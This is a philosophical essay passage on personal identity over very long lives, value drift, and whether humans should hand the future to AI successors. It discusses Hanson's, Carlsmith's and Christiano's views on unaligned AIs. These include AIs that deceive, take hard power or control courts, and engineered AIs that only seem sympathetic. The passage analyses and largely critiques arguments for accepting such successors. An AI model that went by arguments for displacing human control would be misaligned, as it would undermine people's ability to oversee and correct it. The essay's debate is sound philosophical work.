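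Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, is more opposed to radical enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued that some experiences and ways of life have value for human beings that they might not have for another species, and that radically enhanced people could lose what they had good reason to value. So even someone certain to survive the change might have good reason to refuse it.

Against uploading he offered an argument that he called Searle's wager, after John Searle, who denied that running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. By the time uploading is possible, Agar expects, medicine will be able to keep human bodies healthy for a very long time. Let *p* be the probability that uploading kills the patient, *b* what she gains if it doesn't, and *L* what she loses if it does. Uploading is worth it only if

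(1 − *p*)*b* > *pL*.

If *p* is 10%, the gain has to be more than a ninth of the loss. Agar thinks the gain would be much smaller, because the patient already has a long and healthy life ahead of her.

The wager is persuasive for someone who would be happy with a few centuries. It is less persuasive for someone who wants a million years, because even a body that never aged would almost certainly have a fatal accident in that time. She may need backups to live that long, which makes *b* much larger.

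Weir concludes that transhumanists should prefer modest enhancements whichever view of identity they adopt. If continuity is what matters, they should keep as much of it as possible. If a deep fact about identity is what matters, nobody knows which changes would disturb it, so they should change as little as possible. But Vinge and Williams both thought that a person who changed very little could not live forever without becoming repetitive, like a tape loop. Someone who follows Weir's advice and believes Vinge's prediction therefore has no safe way to survive into the far future.

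Parfit's followers can reply that none of this is a disaster, because she does not need to find the exact point at which she would cease to exist. Weir quotes a similar remark by Bostrom, that we might be satisfied if some parts of ourselves survived and flourished. But hardly any direct connections may be left after a million years, and on Parfit's view her concern for that future person should weaken as the connections do. Weir says that he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles.

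### What people count as survival

In the 2020 survey that Bourget and Chalmers reported, most philosophers thought that uploading would be death. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* (2020) describes the case as a "brain replaced by digital emulation" and gives the options as survival or death. The question does not specify whether the replacement is gradual or what happens to the upload afterwards, so we can't infer from the answers what these philosophers think of an upload that has been changing for half a million years.

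The sample is also a reason for caution. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Uploading was one of sixty additional questions, each required for a random sixth of the participants and optional for the rest. Another result bears on Weir's dilemma. Only 14.9% accepted or leaned towards the view that identity is a further fact, which he thinks people must hold in order to care deeply about surviving.

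Psychologists have asked ordinary people which changes would make someone a different person. The best-known experiments are in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), which reports five online studies with American participants.

In the first, 148 people read about Jim, a Chicago accountant who has a car accident in 2049 and receives a partial brain transplant. Each participant read one of five versions, in which Jim either thought and acted exactly as before or had lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants then rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 if nothing else had changed, 2.7 if he could not recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience. The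 neutral point was 4, so on average people disagreed that he was Jim only when he had lost his conscience, and even then fairly mildly.

In the second study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, personality traits 52%, and desires, memories and perception about 40% each. Ratings for memories varied widely. Losing cherished memories of one's parents scored 53%, but forgetting the commute to work scored only 22%, less than losing one's short-sightedness.

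In two other studies, participants judged which traits would follow a soul into a new body (318 people) and which would survive reincarnation (118 people). In both, they thought moral traits were the most likely to carry over, whether or not they believed in souls or reincarnation.

The last study comes closest to the case of a very long life. In it, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had known at twenty-five and not seen for forty years, and rated how far each of 56 changes would alter his true self. Moral changes averaged 62%, personality 45%, memory 36% and preferences 31%. Every moral change scored higher than every change of any other kind.

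Later work supports the main result. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report that they replicated it and extended the study to compare morality with ideology and religion. Heiphetz and colleagues (2018) describe research in which dementia patients who lost their moral faculties seemed less like themselves than those who lost their memory.

Changes for the better count as well. In the last study, the old friend who had become more honest or generous scored about as high as the one who had become more likely to steal, and *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change in either direction disrupts identity more than memory loss does. This looks much like Chislenko's death forward. But people also seem to see some improvements as a person becoming who she really was. Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which participants saw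 morally good behaviour as a stronger expression of someone's true self. A person who grew kinder over ten thousand years might therefore seem to her friends both to have changed greatly and to have found herself, though they would be judging kindness by their own values.

There are two serious reasons not to rely too heavily on these experiments. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that they confuse identity with similarity. When a man comes home from a war cruel and violent, his wife may say that he is not the man she married, but she does not think a stranger has replaced him. Ratings from 0% to 100% seem especially likely to measure how different someone is.

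The participants were also mostly judging other people, whereas premise 3 is about oneself. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that losing one's memories may matter more to oneself than to one's friends. Heiphetz and colleagues give some evidence that the moral effect also applies to oneself. Adults in their research thought they would change more if they lost widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, than if they lost controversial ones, such as those about abortion.

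Premise 3 can hold up against the first objection better than one might expect, because someone choosing an heir has good reason to care about similarity. The wife's worry about her husband is practical, because she needs to know how he will treat her. Strohminger and Nichols think this is probably why moral character matters so much, since people keep track of one another largely to find out whom they can rely on.

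### Finding out whether it is oneself

If moral character is what makes someone the same person, a woman who wants to know whether she will still exist in a million years has to know what the being who exists then will care about. But if she accepts premise 1, that no one alive today can know the motives of far-future successors, she cannot know whether any of them will be her. She therefore cannot use premise 3 to exempt any of them.

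She could say instead that identity is a deep fact that does not depend on her character. Her survival is then easier to defend because, as Weir notes, the intuitive view sets no limit on how much a person could in principle change and still survive. But for the same reason, she can't infer from it what she will be like. If she could survive becoming a tyrant, knowing that the ruler of the galaxy was once her would not reassure anyone else, and perhaps would not reassure her much either.

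She has one advantage over a stranger, which is that she knows roughly what she wants now and could watch herself change and try to stop if she disliked where it was going. This works best over short periods, because the self that keeps watch is also changing. In *Investigating the Moral Self*, people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits gave less weight to morality when they judged whether someone was the same person. If that holds for judgements about oneself, a woman who gradually lost her conscience might become less and less likely to think that anything important had gone, and could sincerely report every century that she was still herself.

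So anyone who wants to preserve herself because she cares how the future goes has to preserve her motives, and she needs the same kind of evidence about her distant self as about a descendant or a machine. The experiments also suggest that the traits she most needs to preserve are ones other people can share. Hating broccoli distinguishes a person from her neighbours better than a capacity for empathy does, but people consider it much less central to who she is. By that standard, a great-great-grandchild with her conscience but none of her memories would be a better heir than a being who remembered her whole life but no longer cared about anyone in it.

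## Hanson's descendants whose values change anyway

Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that humans could understand posthumans if they had enough information. He also thinks that people who expect to leave the future to human descendants should wonder what those descendants will want, much as someone who hopes to live for a million years has to wonder what she will want by then. Human values have changed enormously and will keep changing even if nobody builds an intelligent machine, so our distant descendants would seem strange to us too. He concludes that people who fear artificial successors mostly fear the future, and single out machines because they favour their own side.

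### Mind children

Hanson regards intelligent machines as descendants, an idea he credits to Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky, two pioneers of robotics and artificial intelligence. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) predicts that humanity will be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", though Moravec did not mean this as a warning. He pointed out that people inherit culture as well as DNA, and keep it in their nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture has so far depended on people to maintain it, but machines that could repair, copy and improve themselves could carry it on without us, and our DNA would then be "out of a job".

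Whether such machines would be our children depends on which kind of inheritance matters. Adoptive parents pass on none of their genes, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the child less theirs. But an adopted child already has a human capacity for affection, whereas we would have to work out how to give a machine one.

People still confuse having mind children with surviving. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) includes a researcher's account of a dinner they attended in Silicon Valley. The host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to reproduce biologically, because people could now upload their minds instead. He was treating an upload, which is supposed to be oneself, as a substitute for a child, who is someone else.

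Hanson's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay in *Quillette*, argues that AIs are literally our descendants. Hanson defines "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of a person and her descendants, and he thinks most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and AIs that help to build other AIs will tend to pass these on. He concludes that anyone whose instincts tell her to fight AIs is making "a huge evolutionary mistake", because natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, however odd they are.

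He compares her to someone who wants to ban space travel. Space is much bigger than Earth, so the people who left would eventually dominate those who stayed, and might kill them. Hanson thinks this would be a poor reason to keep everyone on Earth, since the settlers would be our descendants too. He sees AIs as descendants who settle the space of possible minds.

Hanson's analogy is weakest for minds very different from ours, which is where he most needs it. Someone who moves to Mars still has a human brain, as will her children, but nobody knows how much of what we care about would survive in such different minds. Natural selection is also a strange standard for what people ought to want. Few people who use contraception feel that they have failed by that standard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar objection in one of the conversations with Hanson that Frank Lantz paraphrases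 in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Aaronson said that he could decide whom to favour only by moral reasoning.

### Strange descendants without machines

Hanson had already made a broader argument that does not depend on calling machines our children. In their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned that humans would have nothing to offer machines that surpassed them at everything, and that such machines might incidentally destroy what humans value. In his 2012 comment on the chapter, Hanson quoted this warning but replaced the words for machines with "descendants", and he thought it applied just as well.

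Hanson argued that humanity has become more powerful over the long term, that its power has grown at an increasing rate, and that its values have changed faster whenever its power has grown faster. People live at least as long as they used to, so they now see more change in a lifetime, and the old have more reason to dislike the younger, more powerful people around them.

Someone replying on LessWrong objected to relabeling AIs as our descendants. We could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant, but that would be no reason to treat it like a grandchild. Hanson still has to show that AIs would resemble human descendants in the ways that matter.

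Hanson's *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) develops the trends into an argument about the next century or so:

1. Culture can shape human beings in a great many ways.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change.
3. Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.
4. So our descendants will probably soon have very different values, and we may have to live alongside them.

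At fifty times the present rate, someone who lived to eighty would see as much change as 4,000 years would bring at today's rate. The third step is the most speculative, but it mainly affects the timing. If change continued at its present rate, people alive today would never meet the descendants they would find unbearable, but those descendants would still inherit the future. Small losses of value add up over generations just as they do over a very long life.

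The cause of the changes matters as much as their size. If people had mostly changed their values because they found better arguments, we could trust our descendants' values for roughly the reason we trust later physicists over earlier ones. Hanson thinks reason had only a modest influence, which would mean that most of the change was value drift. He says the values that spread belonged to cultures that lasted, grew and attracted imitators, and most people went along with the world around them.

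### Is it only partiality?

Hanson asks why people worry so much more about machine successors than human ones if both would have strange values. He gives his answer in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), written after more than a dozen recorded conversations. The people who worried most also tended to think that human values change slowly, stay close to some human core and respond to good arguments, and that AIs are selfish, deceptive and good at organising a revolt. Hanson finds it hard to explain why these opinions go together unless people are taking sides. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he adds that ignorance makes the fear worse, because fears expand to fill gaps in knowledge.

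But the opinions may go together for a reason other than partiality. Someone who thinks that a mind's values depend heavily on how it came about would expect humans to stay fairly similar and machines to differ from them, whichever side she was on. Hanson allows that seeing differences may lead people to take sides, as well as the reverse. Even if partiality explains why a person believes that machines are dangerous, the belief may still be true. Loyalty to one's own kind might also be a reason in itself to favor humans, whatever their descendants or machines turn out to value.

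Hanson made the comparison again in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As he paraphrases them, they argue that knowing how natural selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. They expect AIs to come to want similarly odd things, most of which would be easier to get if humans were gone. Since few possible states of mind are joyful or valuable, they think the AIs' own lives probably wouldn't be either.

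Hanson replied that this argument proves too much, because selection and training also change human descendants. If it worked, we should expect any descendants who had changed much to be joyless and to kill everyone weaker than themselves. He doubted that happiness is so rare, that people can predict nothing about a mind from its training, and that they can influence it only before it grows powerful.

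His second doubt bears on premise 1. In a 2026 discussion of the essay, Falk Lieder argued that people could have predicted the taste for artificial sweeteners. An animal that needs sugar will evolve a rough way of detecting it, which will also respond to other things that taste similar. Erich Grunewald answered that this kind of prediction might work for sweeteners but hardly for poetry or monasteries. Monasteries are the more worrying example because monks and nuns give up having children. If natural selection could produce people who wanted that, engineers should not be too confident that they can guess what their machines will eventually want. But the sweetener example suggests that they could guess some of it, so both views are compatible with weak unknowability.

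Another reader used the example of an engine to reject Hanson's comparison. Random changes to an engine's blueprint will almost certainly ruin it, but a competent engineer can improve it. On this view, things like fun have a future only if those who love them deliberately create others who also love them. The reader therefore accepts that drift could be dangerous in humans too.

Hanson could answer that human culture has changed a great deal without anyone designing it, and people still laugh. He told Aaronson that laughter, love and law exist because they are useful, which is a reason to expect some version of them to last. But they would then last only as long as they stayed useful. Laughter may help creatures who have to get along in small groups, and a successor might not live like that.

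### What stayed the same

In a conversation that Lantz condensed and paraphrased, AI researcher Katja Grace doubted that human values had changed as much as Hanson claimed. Hanson listed gender, family, work, religion, fashion and cosmology as areas of great change. Grace suggested that people had mostly changed their instrumental values, while core values such as experiencing happiness had stayed much the same. Hanson said the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do.

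Neither Hanson nor Grace offered much evidence. Aristotle reported that nearly everyone called the highest good *eudaimonia*, often translated as "happiness", which counts somewhat against Hanson. But it gives Grace little support, because Aristotle meant something closer to living well than to feeling good, and he added that people disagreed about what it was. A Spartan who died young in battle might have considered his life a success even if he hadn't enjoyed much of it.

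Part of the disagreement is about how to describe a value. Hanson gave the example of someone who loves a particular song. She may not mind if everyone forgets the song as long as they still like hip hop, or if hip hop disappears as long as there is music. She might even accept the end of music if people enjoyed something else that was complex and took skill. Hanson said he knew of no principle for choosing how abstractly to describe what she values. The more abstractly we describe values, the more stable they will look over almost any history.

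Grace gave the example of broccoli, which she enjoys. She wouldn't mind coming to enjoy some other food instead, but she wants to keep having food she enjoys. She thought people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. This seems a fair answer, since a woman can know she would miss music without having a theory of it. But Grace also agreed with Hanson that people often can't tell which of their aims are fundamental. For example, a man may not know whether he wants profits so that people will like him, or wants people to like him because it's good for profits.

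If people are so unsure of their own motives, premise 3 has a problem today as well as in a million years. Grace still thought she could rule some futures out. She would not like a world in which nothing happened except that a number in a ledger got bigger, and she cared whether anyone was there to experience anything. Hanson suggested that AI companies would supply experience if their customers wanted it, but she doubted that it would be cheap or that customers would think that far ahead. Her example suggests that people may be able to recognise some terrible futures without knowing exactly what a good one requires.

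Hanson's best historical example may support Grace's view more than his own. He thinks foragers who took up farming adopted new values, such as obedience to authority, because these suited farmers. As people have grown richer over the past few centuries, the pressure to hold them has eased, and people have partly returned to foragers' values. He says they still accept farmers' hierarchy at work but prefer foragers' art, travel and promiscuity at home. This fits his claim that circumstances change values more than arguments do. But if people can return to foragers' tastes after thousands of years of farming, something must have preserved those tastes, and human nature is the obvious candidate.

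Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, also thought that people had stayed similar underneath. He told Hanson that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would recover from the shock and see a lot of good in the modern world. Hanson replied that such a visitor might just be impressed by our power, and asked Mowshowitz to consider our values separately. We have stopped worshipping the visitor's gods and respecting our family lineages. We also talk back to our elders, and we care more about romance and less about devotion to family.

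Mowshowitz suspected that many of the old attitudes were practical. A man who worshipped Apollo in return for help might stop once he learned that Apollo would not help him. Hanson answered that people do not usually think of their attitudes to marriage, war or death as practical. Both are probably right about some Greeks, so it remains unclear how many of the old values were held for their own sake.

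### Fitting in and sharing values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Hanson's accusation seriously and rejects a good deal of it. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs it in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to commit murder, violate property rights and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
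2. Neither of these things is true.
3. So their greater fear of AIs is an arbitrary preference for their own group.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Hanson defends it partly by arguing that AIs will be more like us than people expect. Companies will build early AIs to do jobs humans do now and to make humans comfortable, so he expects these AIs to share many of our values and habits. Their values would then drift along with ours, at least until AIs dominated the economy. He expects our AIs to differ from an alien civilisation's AIs as much as we differ from those aliens.

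Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that fit into the human economy to AIs that share human values. A spy may work in a ministry for twenty years and be popular with her colleagues without sharing any of the ministry's aims. In his conversation with Grace, Hanson argued that children pressured to act as if they had our values eventually acquire them, and he saw no reason why the same should not happen with AIs. But the pressure may work on children because they have human brains, and people would have to find out whether it also works on machines.

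Breeders have made dogs friendly without understanding their brains, which gives Hanson some support. In a passage quoted in the 2026 discussion, the philosopher Maarten Boudry makes this comparison and argues that AIs remain domesticated as long as humans decide which ones to develop and release. But once AIs became our successors, humans would no longer choose which AIs to keep.

Hanson does not think that peace depends on shared values. He told Aaronson that a woman moving abroad should worry less about whether the inhabitants share her values than about whether they have stable laws and respect property. Aaronson replied that a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s might have found the laws acceptable and still had good reason to look at the culture. Carlsmith similarly objects that Hanson takes too much for granted that laws will continue to protect humans when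 AIs have most of the hard power and may control the courts.

### If drift would ruin the future

Carlsmith is more interested in the other defence of step 2, that future humans will be less like us than people expect. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates this too, but grants it for the sake of argument. Suppose that even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants, like a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, cared about nothing we could recognise as worthwhile. Carlsmith argues that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to steer it more, and should still worry about machines.

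Hanson's comparison gives people a reason to treat human and artificial descendants more alike, but it does not show whether they should trust both or neither. A mother might keep her son away from a neighbour's dog because it bites, then learn that the family dog bites too. She has been inconsistent, but she should not respond by letting him play with both.

Hanson also accepts change because he doubts anyone can prevent it. When Grace suggested delaying change to get more control over future values, he said a delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run. If people cannot steer future values, they have no reason to try. But they would then be putting up with the future because they had no choice, and could still think it was bad.

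### Asking the Greeks

Hanson also says that if our ancestors had foreseen how strange things would get and prevented it, we would not be here. Most people are glad that the ancient Greeks, for instance, did not manage to fix everyone's values permanently, so perhaps we should let our descendants' values change too.

Carlsmith answers that our being glad is the wrong test. Nearly everyone is glad that the process that created them did not produce somebody with different values instead. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we had not interfered. Evidence favours one possibility over another only if it is more likely under the first, but here

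P(glad | good values) / P(glad | bad values) ≈ 1,

so the successors' gratitude tells us almost nothing about whether their values are good.

A better test is whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they had not made us more Greek. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. Carlsmith describes a traditional and hopeful view on which we could explain to Aristotle why nobody is by nature someone else's property, and he would come to agree. If that view is right, preventing later generations from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards.

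Aristotle is a fairly easy case, because his defence of slavery relied partly on the claim that some people cannot deliberate for themselves and are better off with a master, which evidence could refute. A harder case is an Athenian who wants his descendants to tend the family tombs forever. We might be able to change his mind if he thinks neglect makes the dead suffer, but if he values the practice for its own sake, we may have no argument that would persuade him.

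The answer also depends on which Greeks we consider. A slave in the silver mines near Athens would have needed little reflection to approve of abolition. Most surviving evidence of Greek values comes from free men who could write, so some of what looks like a change in human values may be a change in whose values count.

Reflection also has to mean more than getting used to things. Aaronson thought Plato might find the modern world quite ordinary after a decade in it. But if people tend to go along with their surroundings, as Hanson says, Plato might feel the same after a decade in almost any society. His approval would mean more if he had reached it through arguments and evidence.

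The better test, whether the Greeks would approve of us on reflection, creates a dilemma for Hanson. If reasoning played little part in changing human values, the Greeks might be horrified by us even on reflection. Carlsmith points out that following their example would then mean accepting a future that would horrify us even on reflection, and it is hard to see why we should. If the Greeks would approve of us, history is much more encouraging, but it is not an example of the kind of value drift that frightens people.

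Hanson might say that the cause of a change doesn't determine whether people would endorse it. A man may give up smoking because he can't afford cigarettes, and later be glad he did. The Greeks might also approve of values that spread through trade and conquest. But that would be partly luck, and people would need some reason to expect it to continue.

### Value totalitarians

In the 2012 comment, Hanson likened wanting to control descendants' values to totalitarianism. He defined political totalitarians as central powers that try to prevent unwanted political change by controlling social institutions in detail, and "value totalitarians" as central powers that do the same to prevent unwanted changes in values. As he saw it, Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow its progress until people knew how to build descendants with stable, desirable goals.

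He doubted that this was feasible. Designers would need a kind of AI whose goals they could specify clearly, and it would have to be among the first kinds that worked well. Either every team would have to agree on good values, or the first successful team would have to use good values and then stop the others. He was wary of giving anyone so much power. He also noted that people teach their children values but find it revolting when a child becomes too committed to a teaching to question it. Even so, he admitted that value totalitarianism "deserves to be among the range of responses".

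Carlsmith thinks the charge of brainwashing is partly confused. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paper clips. Someone diverts it towards a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. The diversion does not brainwash Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith concedes that current methods of training AIs do not create a mind from scratch, and that they raise more serious worries about brainwashing.

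The boulder example doesn't address Hanson's worry about power, because someone still has to control the buttons. Mowshowitz broadly agreed with Hanson about the dangers of a global authority but said he would accept them to prevent an AI that would destroy everything good.

Carlsmith wants any steering of future values to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about the danger of leaving no such room. In its thought experiment, people in the nineteenth century gain the power to shape our world and use it to lock in their gender roles, colonial hierarchies and attitudes to animals.

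If the Victorians had locked in their values, they would have locked in mistakes by their own standards, which are the right test here, rather than our dislike of those values. Some Victorians already opposed the way women, colonial subjects and animals were treated, and many others might have changed their minds if they had heard more from the women and colonial subjects and understood more about what the animals experienced. Some of our own values are probably mistaken too, but we don't know which.

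The essay recommends that we act as gardeners rather than architects, protecting our descendants from collapse and letting them choose the rest. It argues that the less we know about what future people will want, the less right we have to dictate to them. In Premise 2, the same ignorance is a reason to keep control. But a gardener still has to decide which choices to prevent. If our descendants wanted to spend their lives in pods with artificial lovers, one of the essay's examples, a gardener could let them. She would have more reason to intervene if they planned to put everyone in pods and make it impossible to leave.

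Moravec saw a larger role for humans in shaping their successors than the word "usurped" suggests. He borrowed Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker, and thought humans had gained partial sight and could guide the watchmaker's hand a little. He wanted to nudge evolution towards minds that could see further, without choosing their destination.

Lantz suggests that people who fear AI are worried about catastrophes that civilisations cannot recover from, rather than about where they finally end up. Hanson fears a dead end too, in which a world government forbids expansion into space and humanity slowly decays. He also told Mowshowitz that he would be disappointed if AIs filled the universe with vast uniformity. His relaxed attitude to strange descendants therefore depends partly on his prediction that they will be varied and complicated.

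### An immortal among her descendants

Hanson's argument supports the weak form of premise 1, but it applies to human descendants as well as machines. Anyone who uses the premise against machines alone has to show that machines' values would be stranger or harder to discover than those of human descendants. Carlsmith's doubts about Hanson's economic argument allow for such a difference but don't prove it.

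Premise 2 can still be held as a presumption, though it is harder to follow than it seemed. A society that refuses to hand control to machines still can't keep it, because control will pass to later generations. If unfamiliar values are a reason to be careful with machines, they are also a reason to be careful with those generations.

Premise 3 is the weakest. The changes that made human descendants strange would probably change an immortal too, and changing gradually would not exempt her. When Aaronson said that he identifies with his two-year-old self through the selves in between, Hanson replied that AIs will also change in small steps.

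Suppose she kept her values exactly as they are. Hanson expects each generation to become more capable and richer than the last and to displace it from positions of power, even if people stop dying. The old might be able to retire and live off their investments, though he says this is far from assured if change is fast enough. She would then have survived without any control over the future, which would not be enough if she preferred herself to other heirs because she wanted the future to go well.

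To keep control, she would have to keep holding back everyone who came after her. A mill owner who had taken an elixir of life in 1850 and still ran the government would know his own motives perfectly well, but the rest of us would be locked into Victorian values.

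## Christiano and Soares on leaving the future to aliens or unaligned AI

If premise 2 is only a presumption against successors with unknown motives, we need a standard for what would overcome it. Paul Christiano proposed one in a 2018 essay about unaligned AIs, which are AIs that are not trying to do what their operators want. He asked which of them people should be content to leave the universe to. He thought hardly anyone had worked on this question, and his best guess was that it was the most important one in moral philosophy.

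Christiano was concerned mainly with whether we would be happy with how a successor used the other stars and galaxies, and less with what would happen on Earth. An alien species could use them too, so his question applies to aliens as much as to machines.

A reader objected that if we would be happy with what an AI did, its values must match ours, so it is aligned. This is mostly a disagreement about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its owner wants, so an AI that buys her apples because it wrongly thinks she likes them is aligned. A stranger who plants an orange grove next door for his own reasons is not aligned with her, even if the grove delights her. Christiano wanted to know whether any unaligned AI could be like the stranger and do things we would be happy with for its own reasons.

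### Children and PepsiCo

Christiano distinguished two properties an AI might have. It might be a moral patient, meaning that its welfare matters, for instance because it can suffer. Or it might have preferences that we think it would be morally good to satisfy. He thought the connection between the two was extremely complex and subtle.

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary on the essay, compares AIs with animals, which many people think deserve moral consideration because they can suffer or have rich mental lives. The comparison shows why deserving moral consideration is not enough to make an AI a good heir. Someone can think it is wrong to hurt a tiger without wanting a world arranged to suit tigers. Conversely, a machine that felt nothing might spend a billion years protecting wildlife, and we might be glad it did.

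Christiano thought the AI's preferences matter much more than its welfare for the long-run future, because the preferences determine what happens to everything else. He worried that compassionate people would confuse the two. They might start by arguing, rightly, that people should not mistreat a conscious AI, and end up arguing that people should be happy with whatever it chooses to do.

Christiano suspected that people who trust AI descendants imagine automated children spreading through space and making some strange new kind of art. He thought it would be just as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising profit, or whatever profit had become by then. This might be valuable in itself, but that isn't obvious.

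He said that neither comparison was remotely accurate. But the corporate comparison counts against Hanson's description of AIs as our mind children, because people also made PepsiCo and pass on human culture through it, yet few would leave the galaxy to it.

Christiano also expected that engineers could make AIs that were very good at seeming sympathetic. People might then build something like PepsiCo that seemed more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted that it deserved the universe would look like a monster. He acknowledged the opposite danger, that people would be cruel to machines that did deserve sympathy. Both dangers are reasons to find out what an AI is really like instead of relying on how it seems.

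### How sure would one have to be?

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9,

so a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. A competent aligned AI passes easily, because people who hand it the keys do not really give up control.

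Christiano was very uncertain how much unaligned AIs are worth on average. He guessed that letting them flourish on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, but said that more thought could move this estimate down to 0% or up to more than 90%. At the top of that range, an AI picked at random would be a good successor.

His middle guess of 0.25 could mean that every unaligned AI is worth exactly 0.25, in which case none would be a good successor and there would be no point in studying their motives. It could also mean that a quarter of them are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Then an AI that people think has a probability *p* of being one of the good ones is worth *p* to them, so they need to be more than 90% confident. An AI whose motives they know nothing about gets only 25%, so their ignorance is enough to rule it out, though it may in fact be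 a good heir.

They would need enough evidence to raise the odds that the AI is good from 1:3 to 9:1, a factor of 27. If they used a test that every good AI passed, no more than one bad AI in 27 could pass it too. A pleasant conversation would be far too weak a test, especially with an AI designed to be pleasant.

Aliens raise the bar further. Suppose that if humanity died out, aliens would eventually fill the empty space, and that their future would be worth 0.5. The gamble is now worth

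0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95.

People would need to be more than 95% confident, and no more than one bad AI in 57 could pass the test. One of Christiano's readers made the same point, arguing that if valuable alien life exists, an AI that expands through space and does nothing worthwhile with it is much worse than a nuclear war, because it also takes the space that the aliens would have used.

Another reader pointed out that a bad successor could be worse than nothing. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so an AI indifferent to suffering might give its robot workers the ability to feel pain if this made them more efficient. If bad AIs were worth −1 instead of 0, people would again need more than 95% confidence, even without aliens.

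The 10% risk is part of Christiano's definition, not a forecast. Suppose that people have a probability *s* of aligning their AI, and that if they fail they will get an average unaligned one, worth 0.25. Trying is then worth

*s* + 0.25(1 − *s*).

If *s* is 50%, this comes to 0.625. An AI that was 70% likely to be good would be a better choice, though it would fall well short of Christiano's standard for a good successor. He thought of unaligned successors mainly as a plan B in case alignment turned out to be difficult, and the threshold could then be much lower than 0.9.

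### The golden rule

Besides what humans would gain by their own standards, Christiano considers the golden rule, which he finds very compelling. He wants to help people in extreme poverty and animals in factory farms, who can do little for him in return, largely because he would want their help if the situation were reversed. He feels similarly about aliens, and would hesitate to let the people of Earth harm the people of Alpha Centauri for Earth's benefit.

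Christiano thinks humans may be in a similar position with respect to an unaligned AI. We have all the power because we got here first. If we refuse to build any unaligned AI, we might seriously risk dying out, or building something that nobody would be happy with. A good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand over to a completely alien mind. He would find this argument extremely persuasive if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did, but he admits that it almost certainly would not.

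The people of Alpha Centauri also differ from an unbuilt AI in that they would already exist. Deciding not to build an AI is not unkind to it, just as deciding not to have a child is not unkind to the child. The golden rule therefore applies more naturally to a rule for civilisations in general. Before anyone knows which civilisations will be able to create others, all of them might want the powerful ones to be generous.

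### An alien civilisation in a computer

Christiano illustrated this with an example he called completely insane. People would simulate Earth over and over until an intelligent species evolved and built a civilisation. When that civilisation was slightly less mature than ours, they would show it the real world and hand over control.

This would make sense only if the simulated aliens were safer than we are. Christiano thinks they probably would be, because they would live in computers, where an ecological disaster could not kill them. They might also think a thousand times faster than people, so an AI they built would not have the advantage of thinking much faster than its makers.

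If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet and get another by being the simulated aliens in someone else's computer. Christiano thought this swap would be much better than each civilisation accepting a 10% chance of extinction.

Less generous civilisations could cheat by accepting a new world without giving up the old one. Christiano suggested testing the simulated aliens first and releasing only those who are "nice", meaning they would hand over their own world to simulated aliens rather than risk extinction. If one civilisation in ten is nice, people have to run the experiment about ten times. They might not have to simulate each civilisation in full, because he thought someone could predict what the modern world would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people.

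The test also gives civilisations a selfish reason to be nice, because we could be the ones in the computer, with someone watching to see what we decide. We may lose a lot by handing over the future if we are outside, but doing so may be what gets us out if we are inside. Christiano thought this made niceness a fairly good bet, as long as the people running the test were good at spotting those who only pretended to be nice.

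In the comments, a reader asked whether a successor was meant to be good directly, because we would like what it did with our part of the universe, or indirectly, because handing over to it somehow leads to aligned AI controlling another part. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind, though he found the distinction murky. An indirectly good successor might fill our galaxy with things we thought pointless. We would accept this because the same general practice of handing over had let creatures like us do well somewhere else. But we could never visit them to check, and someone who doubts that other civilisations are making such choices would see no indirect benefit.

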